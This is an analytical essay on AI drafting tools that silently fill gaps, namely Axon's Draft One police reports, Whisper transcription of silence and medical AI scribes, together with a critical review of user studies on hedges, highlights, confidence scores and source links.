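The planted errors are absurd. One of Axon's examples is an international spy network of highly trained squirrels. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration in Warren, Michigan, where the draft cleared a suspect whose alibi involved a time loop. An officer can catch these errors by skimming, so catching them is weak evidence that he would notice a wrong hair colour. A department could learn more by planting plausible errors, such as the wrong colour of car, and counting how many its officers find. The software would have a record of the errors and could still block the report until the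 officer removed them.

Warren sets the minimum change at 10%. WXYZ reports that officers must write that share of the narrative, but Axon also counts deleting or moving words as changes. Replacing a placeholder with text counts too, but deleting one doesn't. If an officer fills five placeholders in a 400-word draft with eight words each, those 40 words meet the requirement without any other edits. The rule also gives officers a small reason to fill in placeholders they should delete.

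Some departments keep their reports in another company's system, so their officers copy the narrative out of Axon's software. A further weakness is that they can copy up to half of it, in pieces of 250 characters, before they have to sign anything.

The guide tells officers to check the draft against the recording and transcript, which appear beside it. However, members of a newly created user role can by default use Draft One and read transcripts but can't play the recordings. Until someone changes that setting, they can check a doubtful sentence only against the transcript, which may contain the same mistake.

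Even careful officers may check drafts less closely after dozens have seemed accurate, as Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, warns in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). This is plausible, but it is his opinion and not a measurement. Placeholders could contribute to the problem, because an officer who sees blanks where the software lacked information may assume that it had a basis for everything else.

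### What reviewers thought of the reports

The available studies compare finished reports, so they can't show whether placeholders have that effect. In Axon's own study, 24 experts scored reports without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the company's results page, *Draft One*, the Draft One reports scored significantly better on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

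An independent study had less favourable results. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, and his colleagues asked 92 police supervisors to review 80 reports from a randomised trial. The supervisors had approved reports for an average of almost 22 years. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, according to a post by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools. The supervisors didn't know which ones, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

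The raters scored the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, a difference Adams describes as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. They also scored them lower on completeness, which makes sense for a tool that works from a transcript. Yet they approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds. Its p-value is 0.038, so a difference this large would be unusual if Draft One made no difference. But the team compared six dimensions of quality, and with six comparisons the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is up to about 26%. There was also no difference in overall quality. Adams and colleagues add that all six estimates favoured the conventional reports, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time in either direction:

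2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031.

That calculation treats the six ratings as independent. A reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several at once, so the true probability is higher. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how many errors it had when compared with the recording.

The managers approved both kinds of report equally often, so the approval rates don't support the claim in the ACLU's post that the ratings are a sign that experienced managers aren't fooled by AI writing. Adams and colleagues conclude that managers notice the missing information and approve the reports anyway, which is also a little strong, because the managers rejected more than three quarters of each kind.

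*No Man's Hand* (2024), an earlier randomised trial of Draft One by Adams and colleagues, found that the tool did not save time. Adams told WXYZ that the software produced drafts quickly but officers then spent time verifying and correcting them. This checking also gives officers a chance to find invented details.

### Keeping the first draft

Suppose a defence lawyer finds a sentence in a police report that doesn't match the recording. The officer may have added it from memory, or the model may have invented it. The first draft would help show which happened, but for a long time Draft One didn't save it.

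In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the model's draft disappeared when the officer copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a public panel that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the model wrote.

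Some departments couldn't identify which reports were written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a disclosure at the end of each AI-assisted report and found more than 3,000 of them with a keyword search.

EFF wants police to stop using these tools altogether, but Axon's own statements support EFF's main finding about drafts. The product has changed since then. The 2026 guide describes usage reports that cover many officers at once and a new setting, off by default and scheduled for release in December 2025. When a department turns the setting on, the software saves the draft, including its placeholders, as it stood before the officer began editing.

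A saved draft therefore extends the life of a placeholder. If the draft asked for checks on the licence and the final report says nothing about them, the lawyer can ask the officer why. What she can establish depends on which records the department has kept:

| Records kept | What the lawyer can establish |
|---|---|
| final report | neither who wrote a sentence nor whether anyone said it |
| final report and first draft | which sentences the officer changed, and which blanks he deleted |
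| final report and recording | whether anyone said it aloud |
| all three | both, with one exception |

A newer feature of Draft One lets the officer type or dictate extra details before the software writes anything, and the model works them into the narrative. The software logs that the officer added details but doesn't store them. If the first draft includes a driver's brown hair but no one mentions it in the recording, the detail may have come from the officer or from the model. A lawyer with all the saved records couldn't tell which, but could if the software stored the officer's additions.

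### State laws and a court in Arizona

EFF predicted that Draft One could not comply with a bill then before the California legislature. That bill is now law, in force from 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The table compares its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, with the Utah Legislature's earlier law, *S.B. 180* (2025).

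| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Disclosure | AI use and the name of each program | AI use |
| Officer's confirmation | reviewed the report, and its facts are true and correct | read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First draft | kept as long as the report | no requirement |
| Audit trail | who used the AI and which footage | no requirement |

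The California law requires a record of which footage went into the report, but this section of the code doesn't require the agency to keep the footage. If a draft outlasts its recording, a reader could see what the model wrote but not what anyone said. A final report can also outlast its first draft, because Axon lets departments automatically delete saved drafts once all the evidence behind them has been deleted. Axon warns against this option in its guide if reports must be kept longer than evidence.

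The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by requiring each police agency to publish which safeguards it uses, including planted errors and minimum edits, and whether officers can switch them off. The state senate passed the bill 28–0 in February, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) does not show that the house passed it.

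ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports two cases in Maricopa County, Arizona, that show how little a judge can learn from a bare disclosure of AI use. In one, a drink-driving case, a state trooper had used a tool called Truleo. His report ended with a notice that all its facts came from the officer's account, but the paperwork didn't include that account. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel wrote that he couldn't tell which allegations an AI had written, found no probable cause and released the suspect.

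The other case involved Draft One and a woman whose relatives accused her of breaking things and holding up a knife. Fenzel rejected the felony charge because the report didn't show that the alleged victim had reason to fear immediate injury. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight, since the report didn't indicate how much the AI had contributed.

Local police say they know of no other commissioner in that court who has raised the issue. Fenzel's objection would apply equally to California's required statement that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part". California also keeps the first draft, which is more helpful, provided that the court gets to see it. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse all AI-assisted narratives, according to EFF.

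### Words written over silence

Draft One's model works from a transcript of the traffic stop, not the audio. The speech model that produces the transcript can also fill in gaps.

Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released in 2022, works much like a language model. Software divides the recording into 30-second windows. One part of the network converts the sound into numbers, and another writes the transcript one token at a time, using the sound and the words it has already written. While someone is speaking, the sound makes some words much more likely than others, but during a pause the model's choice depends mostly on which words usually come next. Whisper can mark a window as containing no speech, but not if the window has ten seconds of talk and twenty of silence, so the model may keep writing after the speaker has stopped.

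In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran a 2023 version of Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained a whole phrase or sentence that nobody had said. This was more common for people whose recordings contained more silence. The figure comes from a 2023 model and short clips of unusual speech, so it isn't an error rate for current products.

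Noise also causes transcription errors. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) ran two versions of Whisper on body-camera footage. Both did well on routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes the transcripts repeated phrases or missed important details. On average, the "small" version's transcript lacked 34.3% of the words in the "base" version's transcript. The paper concludes that the base version was more comprehensive.

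This comparison can't support that conclusion, because neither transcript was a reference made by a person. The extra words might be speech that the small version missed, or words that the base version repeated or invented. Despite its name, "small" is the larger network, so the second explanation is worth checking. The figure does show that two transcripts of the same event can differ a great deal, which an officer who sees only one of them would have no reason to suspect.

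Developers can reduce the problem by running a separate program that removes silent stretches before transcription, so the speech model has less silence to fill with text. But the transcript then won't show how long pauses lasted unless the software marks their length.

### From a consultation to a clinical note

Doctors use similar tools, often called *AI scribes*, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. These recordings can have gaps like the one in the silent traffic stop, because much of a physical examination happens without speech. Suppose a doctor says "Let me listen to your chest", fifteen seconds of silence follow, and she then asks about the patient's sleep. If the draft note includes "Lungs clear", the tool has added a finding that nobody stated in the recording.

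That finding could have entered the note at either of two steps. The speech model may have filled the pause with "That sounds clear", so that the note matches a faulty transcript. Or the transcript may be correct, and the language model may have added the finding because notes that mention listening to the chest usually give a result. A doctor who compares the note with the transcript would catch the second error but not the first.

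The recording wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Fifteen seconds of silence fits an examination with normal results, one with abnormal results that the doctor didn't mention, and no examination at all because someone knocked on the door. Only the doctor knows which of these happened, and she will remember it best on the same day. The table shows what three designs would give her:

| Design | Draft note | How she could find the gap |
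|---|---|---|
| Recording deleted | "Lungs clear" | from memory, if she stops at that line |
| Recording kept | "Lungs clear" | by playing it and hearing no result |
| Placeholder | "[INSERT lung findings, if examined]" | by reading the note |

A placeholder lets the doctor notice the gap even if she doesn't suspect one. The words "if examined" matter because "[INSERT lung findings]" alone would imply that she had listened to the chest, and a tired doctor might type "clear" out of habit. The note would then contain the same unsupported finding, but entered by a person.

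Deleting the recording can protect a patient's privacy, but it makes a later check much harder. If the patient has pneumonia a month later, another doctor who reads "Lungs clear" in the note has no way to find out whether anyone mentioned the lungs. Similarly, if the software kept no count of the images it received, a doctor would have no way to find out that a chest X-ray report was written without an X-ray.

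Studies of time savings don't measure how often AI scribes invent findings. The ACLU's post quotes Adams on a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues, in which AI scribes saved clinicians about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments but didn't reduce their work after hours. The clinicians had chosen to take part, so others might save less. To measure invented findings, researchers would need to record what the doctor examined, for example on video or with an observer in the room, and compare it with the signed note. They would need to do the same for notes that doctors write themselves, because a doctor working from memory or a template can also record an examination that never happened.

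## User experiments on showing uncertainty

A drafting tool could show doubt about "Lungs clear" by writing "I'm not sure, but the lungs seem clear", shading the words, printing a confidence score beside them, or linking them to a line of the transcript. Each method helps only if the doctor notices it and acts differently because of it.

Researchers have tested all four ways of showing uncertainty on volunteers, mostly members of the public or programmers. The questions were usually complete and the model answered some of them wrongly, so the results are only indirect evidence about gaps in the input.

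### Readers' confidence and the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. The 301 participants each judged 40 answers by reading the model's explanation and estimating the chance that the answer was right. Some answers came from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, an older Google model, and were to multiple-choice exam questions. Others were a GPT-4o model's short answers to trivia questions. Participants couldn't see the token probabilities, which the team used as the measure of the model's confidence.

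The first 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities contained useful information that the explanations left out. Readers overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The data don't show that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers any better than other readers did.

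For the other 179 participants, the team varied how sure the model said it was ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). People gave lower estimates when the model expressed doubt and higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

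Length could make some silent completions more convincing. When GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray it had never received, the report's separate findings and conclusion probably made it more believable than the single word "normal" would have been.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only with low token probabilities. They reused the existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording happened to match, and did not test matched wording on new participants. In these ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that matching could help, but people who used such a system for weeks might react differently.

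Judging the model's answers more accurately didn't help participants give better answers themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. In the exam part, where they also chose an answer, they picked the model's 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

A nurse who learns that a blood pressure value is doubtful can look for the missing slip of paper or take another reading, so a warning may be more useful for a gap in the input than for a hard exam question. But wording matched to the model's confidence works only if that confidence falls when the input is missing. Van Buuren's model answered "Asian Football Confederation" every time it was asked without the paragraph, so the matched wording would probably have been "I am sure".

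### Personal and impersonal hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a hedge changes what people do with an answer. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. One group had no AI system. The other three saw four right and four wrong answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. All groups could search the web.

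One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. The second saw half of the answers with a first-person hedge in front, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". The third saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The team assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. The percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model.

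| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8 | 72.8 | 90.2 | 47.8 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6 | 67.9 | 88.7 | 40.1 |

(The group without AI never saw the AI's answers, so its "agreement" is how often people reached the same answer on their own.)

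First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective of a hedge matters, but their evidence is thin because a direct comparison of the two kinds found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy.

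The study did find a difference in how much people wanted to use the system. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.25 without hedges, 3.36 with impersonal hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A company that judges a product by how many people return would therefore have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they had the clearest benefit.

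On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers with first-person hedges were still right less often (47.8%) than people who had no AI (64.7%). The group without AI did best overall, partly because the study used an AI that was wrong half of the time, which few people would choose as a search engine.

The hedges also didn't give a reason for the doubt. When the team asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty, 102 of 186 thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found nothing or had found conflicting information. Others thought it wanted to avoid liability or to seem more human. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure, but the lungs seem clear" might likewise suspect a noisy recording. She would know what is missing and what to do about it if she read "No lung findings in the recording", but this experiment didn't test such wording.

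People react far more strongly to hedges in some settings. *Relying on the Unreliable*, which Steyvers and colleagues describe as a simulated trivia task without real model outputs, measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports these rates, among others:

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
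| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase may have had only about 25 ratings. Still, 4% is far lower than the rate in the medical experiment, where people agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those hedges introduced full answers with links, and participants had to say yes or no to a question they knew little about. A hedge may have much less effect when it introduces a detailed answer than a bare one.

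Product designers already use this research. In its design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, Microsoft recommends first-person hedges and cites Kim and colleagues. One of the page's examples is "I am 60% confident that…", although Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't test percentages. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

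### When a hedge does more harm than good

A hedge can make people reject a right answer as well as a wrong one. Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so they could measure both effects within the same group. The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that were correct.

| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
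| First-person | 92.9 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal | 94.8 | 83.1 | 32.8 | 48.0 |

An impersonal hedge cost 11.7 percentage points when the AI was right and gained 15.2 when it was wrong. If *q* is the share of hedged answers that are right, the net effect on accuracy is

15.2(1 − q) − 11.7q,

which is zero when *q* is about 0.57. By this estimate, the hedge helps only if fewer than 57% of the hedged answers are right. For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives 69%. (The paper's text has 92.2 where its chart has 92.9, and using 92.2 would raise this threshold to 74%.)

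If a product that is right 90% of the time put an impersonal hedge in front of every answer, its users' accuracy would fall by about 9 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it comes from an exploratory analysis and assumes that people would react the same way to hedges from a more accurate system. It suggests that a general warning on every answer can do harm, but that a hedge on values the model supplied for empty fields would probably help, because those values are often wrong.

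Checking also takes time. People spent about 23 seconds longer on a question when the answer had an impersonal hedge (an average of 2.23 minutes, compared with 1.84 without one). First-person hedges added about 11 seconds, which was not a significant difference. If impersonal hedges added as much time in a clinic, one whose software hedged 100 values a day would spend 39 extra minutes on them. That may be worthwhile if 50 of the values are wrong, but not if only one is.

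### Two kinds of highlight in computer code

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part of it is doubtful. Software can instead highlight individual words or values, but it needs some signal to choose them. For Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 30 programmers at a large technology company corrected code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each programmer did three tasks with a limit of ten minutes per task. One task had no highlights, and the other two used different signals:

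- In the *token-probability* version, the software highlighted tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 69%.
- In the *edit* version, it highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change.

To find the likely edits, the team had earlier asked nine other programmers to correct the same code, with six working on each task. The software highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it.

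The two signals differ because token probability measures how predictable a piece of text is, not whether it will do what the programmer needs. When a model names a new variable, it may choose between "total", "result", "answer" and many other good names, so each has a low probability even though none is wrong. A wrong token can also be probable if it's common in similar code.

In one task, the code had to write a number in base 7, and Codex's solution added an unwanted "0" to every result. The token-probability version highlighted correct words, including "if", "else" and "return", while the edit version highlighted only the unwanted "0".

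| Average result | No highlights | Token-probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers finished about a minute sooner with edit highlights than with token-probability highlights. Edit highlights also saved time compared with no highlights, but that difference wasn't quite statistically significant, and neither were the differences in tests passed. The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, since 70% of attempts with no highlights or token-probability highlights reached it, compared with 44% of attempts with edit highlights.

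Programmers largely ignored the token-probability highlights. They left 73.9% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 76.8% of the same tokens without highlights. One programmer found so many highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". The edit highlights changed behaviour, since programmers kept 35.3% of those tokens, compared with 53.5% without highlights.

One might worry that highlighting some text makes people neglect the rest. The paper reports that programmers kept 87.1% of the unmarked tokens in the edit version but only 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights, which could look like neglect. But the second figure includes the tokens that most needed correcting. The paper's averages imply that these made up about 23% of the code. Leaving them out gives

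(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) / 0.77 ≈ 87,

so programmers kept about the same share of the other tokens with and without highlights. This calculation ignores small differences in which tasks people did under each condition, but it gives no sign of neglect.

Highlights also can't mark something the text leaves out, such as the handling of a special case or a paragraph in a clinical note. In the base 7 task, for example, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass every test, but the code then failed in one case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit highlights submitted this incomplete correction, as did three of ten with token-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. These groups are too small to show whether highlights make the mistake more likely.

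The edit version was close to a best case because other programmers had already found the mistakes in the same code. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected, perhaps from records of many users' changes. Such predictions could help with silent completions. For example, if shops often correct the time zone that an agent chooses for their sales reports, the software could highlight that line even when the agent's token probability is high.

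### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways to show a model's uncertainty in its prose answers. The 192 participants had university degrees but did not work in medicine. Each answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four of them right. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on each word based on its token probability. Every group saw the same answer text.

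| Display | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score per answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score per reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading per word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. With a score for the whole answer or scores for reasoning steps, people were less sure of their own answers but agreed with the AI about as often as before. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), possibly because most words in a fluent answer have a high token probability, so a wrong answer can look mostly certain.

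The scores for reasoning steps also led to less checking. People opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because the paper also gives much lower click rates for this group, 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. Accuracy hardly changed, so the diagram may have saved some effort without doing harm. But the model produced the scores itself, so they wouldn't show a gap that the model had failed to detect, while someone who opened the patient's record might find it.

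The experiment can't isolate the effect of showing more or less detail, because the displays also used different methods of estimating uncertainty. The scores for answers and steps came from stated confidence, while the shading came from token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that real products would need different methods too.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted more recommendations with high confidence scores than with low ones. But their decisions were no better overall, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. As with the exam questions, a warning was of little use to people who had no better source of information.

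### Confidence scores in document readers

Commercial *document readers*, which extract values from scanned forms and invoices, often return a confidence score for each field. A score of 95% is hard to interpret unless the buyer knows what has a 95% chance of being true.

Suppose a clearly printed invoice has an issue date, 7 October, but no due date, and the software copies 7 October into the due-date field. On another invoice, the due date is faint, but the software reads it correctly. The table shows what three possible scores should be in each case.

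| What the score measures | Faint due date, read correctly | Date of issue copied into the due-date field |
|---|---|---|
| whether the software read the characters correctly | low | high |
| whether the value belongs in this field | high | low |
| whether the page has a due date at all | high | low |

A score of the first kind doesn't fall when the value is absent, because the software read "7 October" correctly. A person using this score to choose what to check would review the faint but correct date and miss the value that the model filled in without flagging it. The score would also be high for a Veterans Affairs contract if the model had copied an irrelevant amount from the page.

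The other two scores should fall, but that depends on how well the software recognises an empty field. A document reader that uses a language model's token probabilities may do this poorly, because such probabilities were little help in detecting unanswerable questions in Wagner's tests. *Beyond Logprobs* checks more directly by reading the document twice, once with fields to fill and once without.

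A document reader may also leave a field empty, which is correct here. An empty field may have no score, so a rule that sends fields scoring below 80% to a person would miss it unless the rule also covers empty fields.

A buyer can look for these details in the vendor's documentation and then test them. For example, the buyer can take 200 invoices with due dates, cover the date on half of them, and compare the scores. If the software fills in dates on the altered invoices and scores those dates as highly as the real ones, the buyer can't use the scores to detect missing values.

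### Whether people open the sources

A link to the source lets readers check where a value came from, but many don't open it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked a link for 31% to 35% of the AI's answers, depending on the group. Yet they reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers. Some may have read only the titles. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer."

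First-person hedges made people more likely to report doing their own web search (34.1% of answers with a hedge, 23.0% without) but didn't significantly change how often they clicked the links. People used links more often in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, where those shown no uncertainty display used them on more than half of the questions. The paper notes that the prominent search tools and links in its interface may have encouraged checking. Participants in both experiments were paid to answer test questions, so these rates may not apply to a busy nurse.

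Readers may open a source and still miss an error. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each judged three AI recommendations. One recommendation contradicted its supporting source, and only one person noticed. Another broke a requirement in the instructions, such as a budget, and six people noticed.

The wider evidence on links is mixed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer only weakly. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which sources helped people reject wrong answers but made them less willing to ask follow-up questions.

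Research on displays that trace an output back to the user's own input is at an earlier stage. *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) tested a prototype with five features, including "Input-Output Mapping" and confidence indicators. The findings were favourable, but the paper calls them preliminary because the sample was small and the prototype was only a simulation. It would also be hard to credit the benefit to any one feature, since all five were tested together.

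Links work best for values that have a source, and a value the model fills in silently has none. If the software links "81 kg" to the patient's record but not "130", the nurse has to notice the missing link. A label such as "not in the record" would be easier to see, though these experiments didn't test such a label.

### Clarifying questions can reduce checking

The main experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to testing missing input. Their 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing an apartment. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, but the instructions didn't specify whether the user wanted to install it alone or have someone else do it.

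The assistant answered half of the participants immediately and asked the others two questions about their preferences first. Each participant saw three answers, one correct and two that broke a requirement in the instructions. For example, the assistant might follow the user's preference for a professional installer but schedule the work too late.

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing its answers, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept faults in parts of an answer that the questions had covered than in other parts. For example, someone who had told the assistant who should install the lock was more likely to miss a late installation date than a fault in a part of the plan that the assistant hadn't asked about.

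Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a company that measured only trust and satisfaction would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in checking. People's descriptions of their own habits may be no better a guide to how much they check. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI in daily life.

The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer, because the assistant used the replies to tailor its recommendations. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because the two normally occur together. The result suggests a risk in having agents ask questions, which otherwise seems a good way to avoid silent completions. If the bookkeeper in Denver tells her coding agent which time zone to use, she may be less likely to notice a mistake elsewhere in the same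 change.

The faults in this experiment broke requirements the user had been given, so a careful reader could find them by comparing the answer with the instructions. None of these experiments left a value out of the input and compared how people handled the output when the model filled in the value silently, filled it in and flagged it, or abstained.

In a fairly simple test, researchers could give nurses summaries of 20 patient records, five of which had no blood pressure reading. In those five summaries, one group would see an invented value, another would see the same value with the words "assumed, no reading on file", and a third would see only "no reading on file". The researchers could then measure how often the nurses looked for a reading or took a new one, how long this took, and how often they doubted values that were in the record. They could also use the other 15 summaries to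 check whether nurses who see some flags check the unflagged values less carefully.
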